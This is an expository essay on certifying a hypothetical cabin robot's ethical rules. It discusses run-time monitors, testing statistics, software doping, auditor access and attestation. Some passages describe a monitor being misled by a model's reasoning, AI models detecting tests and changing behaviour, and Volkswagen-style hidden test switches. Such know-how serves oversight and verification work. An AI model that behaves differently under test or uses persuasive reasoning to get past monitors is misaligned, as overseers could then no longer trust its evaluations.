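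Reading a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when it also sees the model's actions. Exame describes a simulation in which one OpenAI model reviewed records of violations by another. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations sound justified. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. In other experiments, the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions did not reveal.

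In certification, it makes sense to give alarming records more weight than clean ones. If the cabin robot writes that a passenger refused and then touches her, the inspector has good evidence of a fault, but records that contain nothing alarming tell the inspector much less.

### A small monitor that can overrule the robot

Aviation regulators have long approved aircraft flown by pilots, whose behaviour nobody can fully verify. Some aircraft also have software too complex to verify completely. One way engineers address this is run-time assurance, in which a small, separately verified monitor checks the complex software during operation and overrides it when necessary.

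The F-16 fighter has carried a system of this kind since 2014. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, perhaps having blacked out during hard manoeuvring, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a related arrangement on the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The standards organisation ASTM International has published a practice, F3269, for applying run-time assurance to aircraft with complex functions.

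The monitor does the same job as the ethical governor, and the cabin robot could use one as follows.

1. The trained controller proposes an action, such as guiding the passenger in row 14 by touch.
2. The monitor reads the four facts (evacuation, blocked aisle, agreement, crew order) from its own sensors and switches.
3. It looks up the proposed action in the table of 48 state-action pairs.
4. If the table permits the action, the monitor lets the motors carry it out. Otherwise, it substitutes an action from a fixed list.
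5. It repeats the check many times a second, including while the robot is holding someone, so that it notices a change of mind or a new order.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to state. Let *s* be the recorded facts, *P*(*s*) the set of actions that the rules permit, *a* the proposed action and *f*(*s*) the substitute, which the maker has chosen so that it always belongs to *P*(*s*). Then

output = *a* if *a* ∈ *P*(*s*), and *f*(*s*) otherwise.

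Either way, the output belongs to *P*(*s*). This holds however the controller chose *a*, even if it chose at random. Model checking can confirm that the monitor's code matches these lines without anyone having to interpret the weights.

The guarantee holds only if every command to the motors passes through the monitor, the monitor reacts before the robot's hand arrives, and the recorded facts are right. The robot must also be able to carry out the substitute without the trained controller. For the F-16, the substitute is always a climb. The cabin robot is permitted to hold still in 14 of the 16 states, and a simple program can make it do so.

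The other two states are evacuations in which somebody blocks the aisle and the crew have not ordered a halt. If she has not agreed to be touched, the substitute is voice guidance, which a recorded message could provide. If she has agreed, the repaired rules require the robot to guide her by touch, but only the trained controller can do that. If it fails, the monitor can't guide her instead. The maker would have to build a second, simpler guiding program or persuade the regulator to accept a recorded message as the emergency substitute. In general, a monitor can prevent a forbidden action much more reliably than it can produce a required one.

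The monitor also has to recognise when the controller proposes a touch. An action model sends joint movements to the motors without labelling them "guide by touch", and in a narrow aisle an arm might brush against several people. The maker can simplify the problem by keeping the arm folded against the robot's body with a mechanical lock that releases it only when the monitor permits touching. The monitor then needs to control only the lock, which an inspector could check in an afternoon. The robot's body might still bump into a passenger, but its ordinary collision controls handle that risk.

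### Can a simple monitor recognise a refusal?

The obvious objection is that the monitor is simple only because it leaves out the difficult task of recognising which passengers are frightened or have agreed to be touched. The F-16 can use a map to locate the ground, but a robot among passengers has no equivalent source for this information. If recognising consent takes a large trained model, the monitor depends on the kind of component it was meant to guard against.

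The objection applies to some facts more than others.

| Fact the monitor needs | Possible source | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The crew have ordered the robot to hold still | A button that each flight attendant carries | Low |
| The crew have ordered an evacuation | The aircraft's evacuation signal, if it has one | Low |
| A passenger is blocking the aisle | Depth sensors facing along the aisle | Moderate, since she may be moving slowly in a queue |
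| The passenger agrees to be touched | A spoken or gestured yes | High |

Detecting agreement is the only check that clearly needs a trained model, and the maker can limit the damage from that model's mistakes by having the monitor treat passengers as not having agreed until it receives a clear yes to a direct question. The agreement would lapse after a minute or so. Silence, confusion or an unfamiliar language would leave the arm locked, so the monitor would not have to recognise every form of refusal. It could still mistake something else for a yes. Some willing passengers would also get only spoken help, which could slow everyone behind them in an evacuation.

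A monitor that tries to judge the whole situation performs much worse. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's learned governor for a robot arm missed almost a third of unacceptable conduct and classified 324 of 1,497 acceptable descriptions as unacceptable. An airline would be tempted to switch off a governor that stopped more than a fifth of legitimate tasks. The governor's error on new examples rose during training while its error on the training examples fell, a sign that it was memorising cases. It also judged a written description of the task before the robot started, so it could not detect a passenger changing her mind once the task was under way.

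A trained consent detector can still be useful if it fails at different times from the controller. Suppose the controller reaches for an unwilling passenger once in 200 encounters, and the detector wrongly records a yes once in 100. If the errors are independent, an unwanted touch happens once in 20,000 encounters. If the same dark cabin or smeared lens causes both errors, the rate could be as high as once in 200, the same as with no detector. Robocurve's experiment with blurred images suggests that such shared failures are a real danger. An inspector should therefore ask for separate sensors, such as a microphone for the detector if the controller relies mainly on cameras, and for tests that expose both parts to the same bad conditions.

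Distress is harder because it is not among the four facts. The maker could use a physical sign of it, such as a passenger pulling away. A force sensor in the robot's hand can detect the pull, whatever language the passenger speaks, and a few lines of code can open the hand when the pull exceeds a set limit. An inspector can measure that limit with a spring balance. But a passenger who said yes and then froze in fear would not pull, so the sensor would not detect her distress. A flight attendant might see the fear in her face and press the hold button, so the approval could require a crew member to stay within sight whenever the robot is guiding someone by touch.

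## What tests from outside can show about a robot's internal rules

A robot's maker may refuse to hand over its code and training records, or may have bought the controller from a supplier that refuses. The inspector then has only black-box testing, with a robot, a mock-up cabin and some volunteers. The approval has to cover flights with passengers the robot has never encountered, and the inspector cannot predict its behaviour there without knowing which rules it follows. But different rules can produce the same behaviour in every test.

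The faulty controller that ignored the crew while clearing an aisle differs from the corrected version in only two of the cabin robot's 16 states, both of which combine an evacuation, a blocked aisle and an order to hold still. An inspector who stages the other 14 will see both versions behave identically. The robot could do any of three things in each untested state, so 3² = 9 controllers fit the inspector's observations, and only one of them obeys the rules throughout. If the inspector leaves out every evacuation with a blocked aisle because they are awkward to stage, four states remain untested and 3⁴ = 81 controllers fit, of which still only one is right. Most makers would not choose among the 81 at random, but the inspector cannot tell a careful maker from a careless one by the test results.

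Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. Testing all 16 states would remove it only if the robot responded only to the four facts. A trained controller also receives data about the light, the noise and the passenger's age and posture, and its behaviour may depend on any of them. If every volunteer who refused help was sitting down, the inspector can't say what the robot will do when a standing passenger refuses.

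A regulator has reason to care why a robot acts as it does, even though passengers experience only its actions, because the same behaviour can have different causes that call for different responses. Alaieri and Vellino go further in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, arguing that an ethical robot must follow ethical norms because of a process that morally obliges it to. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It may have the wrong limit in its memory, or it may have calculated that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. Similarly, the cabin robot might take the arm of a passenger who said no. If it misheard her, a better microphone will solve the problem. If it heard her but gave priority to an on-time departure, a better microphone will make no difference, and the robot will do the same to the next passenger who is slow to sit down.

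### Random trials and planned scenarios

Suppose the inspector lets volunteers behave as they like, varies the alarms and crew orders at random, and the combination that exposes the missing crew-order check comes up on average once in 10,000 trials. The chance that one trial misses it is 0.9999. The chance that 10,000 independent trials all miss it is

0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so after 10,000 trials the inspector would still have a 37% chance of having seen nothing wrong. Getting that chance below 5% would take about 30,000 trials.

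An inspector who has the written rules can test the robot much faster, even without the code. The inspector lists the facts that the rules mention and stages every combination of them. In one of the 16 scenarios, a volunteer who has agreed to be touched stands in the aisle, the evacuation alarm sounds, and somebody playing a flight attendant presses the hold button. The faulty controller takes the volunteer's arm and fails on the first run.

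Twenty yes/no facts would give more than a million combinations. Software testers handle this by covering combinations of a few facts at a time, since most faults depend on only a few conditions. For the cabin robot's four facts, five well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two, and eight can cover every combination of any three. The crew-order fault needs three conditions, so the eight tests are certain to expose it, while the five might not. Even with 20 facts, a few dozen tests can cover every combination of any three.

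Testers need separate scenarios for timing, such as a crew order that arrives while the robot is already holding someone, or two passengers blocking the aisle at opposite ends.

Scenarios based on the rules also have the same gaps as the rules, such as the passenger who has fallen in the aisle. Volunteers told to be difficult might think of that case. Charisi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a program generates random situations and adjusts them as it goes, to cover a wide range of what could happen in practice. The inspector should keep some scenarios secret, because a maker that knows them all can train the robot to pass only those.

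### How many clean trials are enough

Scenarios are good at finding faults. If they find none, the regulator will want to know how often the robot could still fail. Let *p* be the true probability of failure in one trial. The probability of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

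*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The table assumes that each staged encounter with the cabin robot takes two minutes.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours |
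| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 hours |

Ten mock-up cabins running 40 hours a week would need about six months for the last row, which would be expensive but not unreasonable. The limit these tests would establish is also less strict than it sounds. If each robot offers help 200 times a day, a fleet of 500 robots that failed once in 100,000 encounters would grab an unwilling passenger about once a day.

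A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the inspector would need roughly 470,000 trials to support the same claim. If the maker responds by changing the software, strictly the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different version. The trials also have to be independent. If thirty volunteers each repeat their part 10,000 times, the results are strong evidence only about how the robot behaves with those thirty people.

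Software engineers ran into the limits of testing long before anyone wanted to certify ethics. Life-critical aircraft systems may need a failure probability as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated what it would take to confirm such a figure by testing. A system that reliable fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of a single copy would take about 1.1 million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

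One shortcut is to extrapolate from the improvement seen as programmers find and fix bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six fixes. If that trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 fixes to reach the aviation target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years, because the later bugs cause failures so rarely that almost no test triggers them. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

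This matters more for some of the cabin robot's rules than for others. Nobody is likely to demand that the chance of the robot touching someone's arm against their wishes be as low as one in a billion, and 300,000 trials might satisfy a regulator. A robot that stops in the aisle during a fire can cause deaths, so the aviation figures are a fairer comparison for that failure.

### The evidence from self-driving cars

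The best-known application of this arithmetic is to driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

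At the time, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the figure that had once looked out of reach. That is more than enough to assess common outcomes. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. In an independent study of about 50 million of these miles, insurance researchers counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026). But Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo still does not have enough miles to assess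 fatal crashes separately.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than average drivers where they operate. It is a less helpful model for approving a new robot, because Waymo gathered the evidence by carrying the public, so the record could not have justified the first trips. Waymo decides whether a software release is ready using a safety case, a structured argument like an assurance case, and later checks the driving record to see whether that process worked. The miles also accumulated over several years and many software versions, so adding them together assumes that no recent update made the cars worse.

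Averages can also hide poor results in one place or group. According to Clubic, the robotaxis in the insurers' study crashed 68% less often overall but 4% more often in Austin. A cabin robot could have an excellent overall record but do badly with deaf passengers, and an inspector would not notice unless the results for those passengers were reported separately.

Kalra and Paddock recommended regulations that change as evidence comes in. For the cabin robot, this might mean approving it first for boarding only, with a flight attendant beside it, and allowing more after it had dealt with a few hundred thousand real passengers. Evacuations are too rare to provide enough evidence for this approach.

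### Fewer trials, and what simulation assumes

The inspector can save a great many trials by testing rare situations on purpose and correcting for their rarity afterwards. If situation *i* makes up a fraction *qᵢ* of all encounters and the robot fails in it with probability *pᵢ*, then

overall failure rate = Σ *qᵢ* × *pᵢ*

If the combination of evacuation, blocked aisle and crew order arises once in 10,000 encounters, 300 trials of that combination without a failure would show that the robot fails in it at most about 1% of the time. The combination would then add at most 1 in 1,000,000 to the overall failure rate. Random trials would need about three million encounters to support a limit that low. The smaller number of trials is enough only if testers know how often each situation occurs and have listed them all. A situation they missed adds nothing to the calculated failure rate, however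 often it happens.

Simulation can supply the trials. According to GlobalSpec, Kalra and Paddock's report suggested it as a supplement to road testing, along with scenario tests, accelerated tests and pilot studies. A hundred computers, each running at 100 times real speed, could simulate the cabin robot's 10,000 hours of encounters in about an hour. Simulations can also include passengers who fall, panic or catch fire, which tests with volunteers cannot.

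Butler and Finelli worked out when this kind of speed-up is enough. If testing one input takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would still need over a million years of testing to show a failure at the aviation target, while one that receives a single input a day would need 1.3 years. The cabin robot's decisions about touching people come minutes apart, which is closer to the slow system, but its balance control must react many times a second, which is closer to the fast one. Butler and Finelli warned that each input usually takes longer to test in a slow system, and that somebody must also determine whether each answer was right. A program can check a simulated touch against the table of 48 state-action pairs, but it cannot determine whether the touch would have frightened anyone.

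The larger assumption is that simulated passengers behave like real ones. Suppose one real passenger in 1,000 does something that no simulated passenger does, such as freezing in fear after saying yes, and the robot mishandles half of these people. Its true failure rate is then at least 1 in 2,000, even if it handled a billion simulated encounters perfectly. The inspector can partly check for this by comparing the results of several hundred scenarios run in both the simulator and the mock-up. This comparison is worth making because the grid model of the e-puck rescue predicted the real robots' behaviour so badly.

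### When a product behaves differently under test

All of these calculations assume that the robot behaves in the test as it will in service. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented case of a product that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the full emissions controls only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars had passed their laboratory tests, but researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while the cars were driven on the road.

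More laboratory tests would not have helped. Under the rule of three, 300,000 tests without a failure would have implied a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, but only for cars in laboratories.

A cabin robot would have similar clues that it was being tested. A mock-up on the ground has normal air pressure and no engine vibration, and a dishonest maker could program the robot to ask permission only under those conditions. A trained robot might learn the same behaviour without anyone intending it, if it practised asking permission mostly in a mock-up. Researchers have found that AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour in response.

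*On the Detection of Doped Software by Falsification* (Biewer and Hermanns, 2022) defines software doping as hidden functionality that exists only in the manufacturer's interest. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2021) point out in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* that doping is not a bug, because the manufacturer intends the behaviour. The manufacturer's own testers therefore have no reason to report it, so someone outside has to look for it in the finished product, usually without knowing how the product works.

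To do that, the tester needs a definition that refers only to inputs and outputs. D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, in *Is your software on dope?*, provided a set of them. One of these, in simplified form, compares a standard test input *i₀* and its output *o₀* with a slightly different input *i* and its output *o*. The product is clean if

distance(*i*, *i₀*) ≤ *κ*ᵢₙ implies distance(*o*, *o₀*) ≤ *κ*ₒᵤₜ

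where the two *κ* values are tolerances fixed in advance. For a car, *i₀* is the official sequence of speeds and *i* is the same sequence with small changes. An honest car emits about as much as before. A car that recognises only the official sequence may emit far more. Biewer and Hermanns combine the definition with a search method that looks for changes that break it, so the tester does not have to guess which ones to try. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, extend the analysis to software that makes high-risk decisions, where it may help the people overseeing the software to notice discrimination.

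The cabin robot's inspector could start with a test in which a volunteer playing a passenger in row 14 says no and the robot leaves her alone. The inspector would then repeat the test with changes to the row, the lighting, the volunteer's clothes and the air-pressure reading, and with recorded engine noise. If the robot takes her arm in any version, it has a fault, whether or not anyone intended it.

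The definition is harder to apply to ethical rules than to exhaust fumes, because some tiny changes in input, such as from "thanks" to "no, thanks", should change the robot's behaviour completely. Inspectors therefore have to compare only inputs that differ in features that ought not to matter, and choosing those features is itself an ethical judgement. A maker that knows the test's tolerances can also program the robot to change its behaviour just outside them. Inspectors could travel unannounced on ordinary flights and refuse the robot's help, which would be the equivalent of West Virginia University's road measurements.

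### Comparing a robot's answers with those of ethicists

To count failures, an inspector must also be able to recognise them. This is simple when the robot touches a passenger who has refused contact, but much harder when an unwilling passenger is holding up an evacuation, because the inspector has no agreed answer to compare with the robot's choice.

Anderson and Anderson (2014) compared ethicists' answers with those of GenEth, the program mentioned earlier that learned principles from scored pairs of actions. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas about reminding patients to take medication, asking patients to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and taking control of a car from its driver. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 of the dilemmas, and a majority did on the other 11. The Andersons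 call this an ethical Turing test, after the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge machine intelligence by comparing a machine's answers with a person's.

The 88% agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. About 60% of the questions were cases from which the program had learned. Of the eight driving questions, for example, only two were new. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. The test also had only 28 dilemmas, so even if the program had matched on all of them, the true rate of disagreement could still have been about one in ten.

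The program also had an easier task than a robot has, because people had already converted each dilemma into numbers for harm, autonomy and so on. The test therefore covered the principle but not the ability to recognise what is happening in a cabin.

Charisi and colleagues argue that every objection to Turing's original test applies to the ethical version. One objection is that a machine can give convincing answers without having whatever the answers are supposed to indicate. Language models have made this objection more pressing. PsyPost's *AI generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers study finds* describes a survey in which 286 American adults compared ten pairs of explanations of why an action was right or wrong. In each pair, a person wrote one explanation and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other. The participants rated GPT-4's more highly. The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff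 told Scientific American that such models reason about morality far better than the average person. That may be true of their written answers, but the models that tried to carry out harmful tasks with real robot arms in the RoboHarm tests could presumably also have written a good paragraph on why the tasks were wrong.

The comparison helps a regulator more with validation than with verification. The maker could present the cabin robot's 16 states to a panel of flight attendants, passengers with disabilities and ethicists, and ask what a robot should do in each. If the panel agrees with the repaired rules in 15 states and splits over the reluctant passenger in the aisle, the regulator knows which choice needs a public decision. The Andersons take a stricter position in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, where they write that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists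 disagree. The robot could follow this advice during boarding by calling a flight attendant, but in an evacuation it might block the aisle while it waited.

### A checker for every program is impossible

Mathematicians have long known that no program can correctly report, for every possible controller, whether it will ever touch a passenger who has not agreed. An inspector with the complete code therefore cannot rely on such a program to avoid these problems.

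No checker can determine, for every possible controller, whether it will ever break rule 1. For any computer program *Q*, someone could build a controller that keeps the robot still while running *Q* and takes the nearest unwilling passenger by the arm if *Q* finishes. This controller breaks rule 1 exactly when *Q* finishes, so a checker that worked for every controller could also determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs share or all lack. Obeying a set of ethical rules is one of the properties his theorem covers.

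The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives a correct yes or no for every possible program. It still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the check of the cabin robot's 48 state-action pairs, and checkers that sometimes return "don't know", so it does not show that a robot's ethics can't be verified. Strictly, the theorem does not apply to a real robot, whose memory is finite. Even so, nobody could examine every possible state, because a single gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of about 8 billion of them.

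A regulator can refuse to certify a robot when the checker returns "don't know". The checker then doesn't have to handle every design, because the maker must submit one that it can handle. Johnson and Butler similarly argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of aircraft computers is tractable only if engineers design the system for it, and that calculating reliability is tractable only if few parts interact, in simple ways. A cabin robot with a small governor and a mechanical lock on its arm meets these conditions much better than one whose rules of behaviour are spread across a billion weights.

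This policy will exclude some good robots. A trained controller might recognise fear in a passenger's face better than any governor, but its maker could not prove it. The maker could keep the trained controller and put a checkable monitor around it, as with run-time assurance, or use training only to produce a rule. The Andersons took the second approach with a NAO robot that reminds patients to take their medication. The learning finished before the robot went into use, and it produced a principle that anyone can read and an inspector can dispute: the robot should challenge a patient's refusal only if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare.

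### How much an inspector is allowed to see

Testing a robot and reading its code differ in how much access they give, and several other arrangements fall between or beyond them. The table compares four levels of access, using the cabin robot's missing crew-order check and a hidden switch like Volkswagen's as examples.

| Access | Missing crew-order check | Hidden switch |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Appears if the inspector stages the right scenario | Appears only if a test differs enough from the one the switch detects |
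| Internal records | The log shows an order arriving and the robot carrying on | May appear as an unexplained change of mode |
| Full code and weights | Visible in the order of the instructions | Visible in written code, very hard to find in weights |
| Resident inspectors | The inspectors may learn whether the engineers already knew | The inspectors may hear why somebody wanted it |

Internal records considerably reduce underdetermination. Two robots may both leave a passenger alone, one because it recorded a refusal and the other because it calculated that the aisle was too narrow. They look the same from outside, but their logs differ, and they will behave differently in a wider aisle. Charisi and colleagues propose that ethical robots carry an ethical black box, which would record data as an aircraft's flight recorder does, including the internal states of the robot's ethical governor.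 They intend it mainly for accident investigators, but an inspector could read the same data after each staged trial. They also imagine a standard "Ethics Markup Language" that makers would use to set out a robot's ethics for regulators, with protection against hackers. A rule-based governor's records are stronger evidence than a trained model's written reasoning, for the reasons given earlier.

Full access has stronger support among people who audit AI systems. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss failures and struggle to explain the ones they find. With the model's weights, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. They can also study parts of the model separately and test whether slight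 retraining brings out harmful behaviour. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to the training data, design documents and results of the company's own tests. They argue that companies can protect trade secrets by having auditors work on company premises or through a restricted connection, under legal duties of confidentiality.

A reader who trusts the labels in a program can misunderstand what it does, even with the complete code. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed the engine software of Volkswagen cars and found that the function for detecting emissions tests was described as acoustic, as if it controlled noise. An inspector skimming the documents could have missed it, but somebody who worked alongside the engineers might have asked why a noise setting affected the exhaust.

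AI companies began to accept embedded outside evaluators in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access much like that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot block their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI may remove confidential material and ask for delays.

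These arrangements let outsiders see things that no test of a finished robot could show, including failed experiments that never reached a product. The comparison with bank examiners is somewhat generous, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas the AI companies chose their evaluators and agreed the terms. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access may also hesitate to publish something embarrassing, even if nobody asks them to hold back. A public authority could remove that pressure by making access a legal condition of approval, as Germany does by letting its vehicle authority demand the algorithms of self-driving cars.

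Few regulators could afford to station staff with every robot maker, and they may not need to for the cabin robot. The authority could require the governor's code and the robot's logs in every application, test the whole robot in scenarios the authority has written, and station inspectors only with makers whose robots rely on trained behaviour to decide whom to touch. If a supplier won't disclose the main controller's weights, the maker can still apply, provided the governor and the lock on the arm can stop any action that controller outputs.

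## Confirming that the approved controls are installed and stay installed

Type approval covers a design. An inspector approving the cabin robot examines its files and perhaps two or three units, but the robot that arrives at a departure gate a year later is a different unit. Its maker may have shipped a newer version, a repair shop may have restored an old one, or the operator may have switched off a governor that stopped too many tasks. The faulty controller that ignored the crew differs from the corrected one mainly in the position of one line, which nobody could see from outside. Someone could also tamper with the controller, and *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that small changes can reverse an ethical controller's behaviour.

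Gate staff can't read code, and they have a few minutes at most to check a robot. Computer security engineers have a standard way to confirm which software a remote machine is running, and it would work fairly well for robots.

### From the approved file to the register

The authority starts by taking a fingerprint of the approved software with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and moving one line changes it completely. The fingerprints have to cover everything that affects the robot's conduct, including the governor's code, the table of permitted actions, the main controller's weights and the settings. If the authority left out the settings, an operator could make a passenger's agreement last a day instead of a minute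 and the fingerprints would still match.

A fingerprint identifies a file but does not show who approved it, so the authority signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the authority signed the list and that nobody has altered it since.

The robot then needs a trustworthy way to measure its own software, because a modified program could simply display the approved fingerprint. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a reference document for internet engineers, describe how to do this in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, before starting it. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system, which can in turn measure the governor. No program measures itself. A security chip can store the results as one running value:

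*m*′ = H(*m* ‖ H(program))

Here H is the hash function, *m* is the old value, *m*′ is the new one, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Later programs can add to this value but can't reset it, so an altered bootloader can't erase the evidence that it was altered. Secure start-up also prevents the robot from starting any program that lacks a valid signature.

Attestation takes place at the gate, where the airline's system sends the robot a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number and the stored measurements, using a key that never leaves the chip. Because the number is new each time, the robot can't replay a report from last week, when it still had the approved software. A server checks the signature and compares the measurements with a public register of approved versions.

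Birkholz and colleagues note that manufacturers typically supply the reference values for this comparison. For certification, the authority should supply them after its inspection, since a manufacturer that could add entries to the register could approve its own updates.

The cabin robot would contain several computers, perhaps one for speech, one for balance and one for the lock on its arm. In such a machine, each computer produces its own evidence and a lead computer passes it all on. Even perfect evidence from the main computer would be little help if the lock's computer could not produce any, because the lock keeps the arm away from passengers.

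### What a match does not cover

A match shows that the robot started the software the authority examined, but not that the software is good. If a regulator had approved Volkswagen's engine software without finding the hidden test detector, every car running it would have matched. Measurements taken at start-up also do not detect an attack that later alters a program in memory.

A match also doesn't show that the sensors work. Many robots use software called ROS 2 to connect their parts, and its security extension authenticates programs and encrypts the messages between them. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that this protection starts only when a message enters the system, so it can't establish that the data reflect the robot's real surroundings. A cabin robot with tape over its camera could pass attestation. A staff member could catch many such faults in half a minute by standing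 in front of the robot, declining its help aloud and pressing the hold button.

Commands sent from outside the robot are a bigger problem. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, and a person can control some humanoids remotely. The software on the robot could exactly match the approved version while its commands came from an unapproved model. The server could produce attestation reports too, but its operator might replace the model every few months.

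The run-time monitor described earlier offers an easier solution, because its guarantee holds no matter how the proposed action came about. If the governor and the arm lock match the register, a remote operator can't make the robot take the arm of a passenger who has no recorded agreement, unless the operator can also write to that record. The operator could still make the robot insult her, because none of the three rules covers speech.

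### A check at the gate

Suppose a gate agent holds the airline's phone against a panel on the cabin robot's chest. A printed code would be useless alone, because anyone could copy it, so the phone uses short-range radio to send the random number and collect the signed report. It forwards the report to the authority's server and displays an answer like this one:

| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number 0417, which the agent compares with the number engraved on the robot |
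| Software | Matches approved version 3.1 |
| Approved uses | Guidance by voice; guidance by touch during boarding |
| Conditions | Single-aisle aircraft, crew member within sight |
| Approval ends | 31 March |
| Safety notices | None |

The unalterable identifier in China's proposed standard would supply the first line but not the second.

Birkholz and colleagues list three ways such a check can fail. The evidence may not satisfy the server's policy, the server's answer may not satisfy the policy of whoever relies on it (here the airline), or the server may be out of reach. For the cabin robot, the airline and the authority could agree on these responses:

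| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Software matches and the approval covers this flight | The robot may work |
| Software does not match, or the chip does not reply | The robot may not work, and the authority receives the report |
| Approval has expired or excludes this aircraft | The robot may not work until the authority renews or extends the approval |
| No network | The agent accepts a signed answer less than 24 hours old; without one, the robot may not work |

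The last row depends on the robot collecting an answer in advance. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because a traveller likewise shows a document that a trusted office issued earlier. In their background-check model, the airline sends the evidence to the server each time. A stored answer works without a network but can be out of date, so an approval withdrawn at noon might still look valid the next morning. The robot's software could also change after the server issued the answer. The phone can detect that by requesting a new report from the chip and comparing it with the fingerprint in the stored answer.

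Most mismatches would probably have innocent causes, such as an update that the robot installed overnight and the authority has not yet registered. But even so, if 500 robots took four flights a day each and 1% of checks failed because of network or paperwork problems, staff would turn away 20 robots a day and would soon be tempted to let robots board despite failed checks. A passenger whose guide robot was turned away would need a person to help her instead. The robot should block all updates between the gate and landing, or the check would not cover the software used during the flight.

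### Verifying claims about secret software

A fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the contents of a large file, so a maker can publish the fingerprint of its controller and keep the controller secret. The authority may still want evidence that the secret software has some property, and two techniques can provide it without disclosing the software.

One method uses an enclave, an area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The maker loads its controller into the enclave, the inspector loads a test program, and the hardware signs a statement containing the test result and the fingerprints of both programs. The inspector learns only that the controller with this fingerprint passed this test.

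*Privadome* (Pillai, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system for delivery drones. Protected hardware on the drone runs software that blurs faces, records which programs may receive the video, and signs that record for any citizen who asks. The system needed modest extra computing and power on a board like those in real drones. The paper also reports that India required protected hardware for its higher "Level 1" drone certification, but only certified software for "Level 0".

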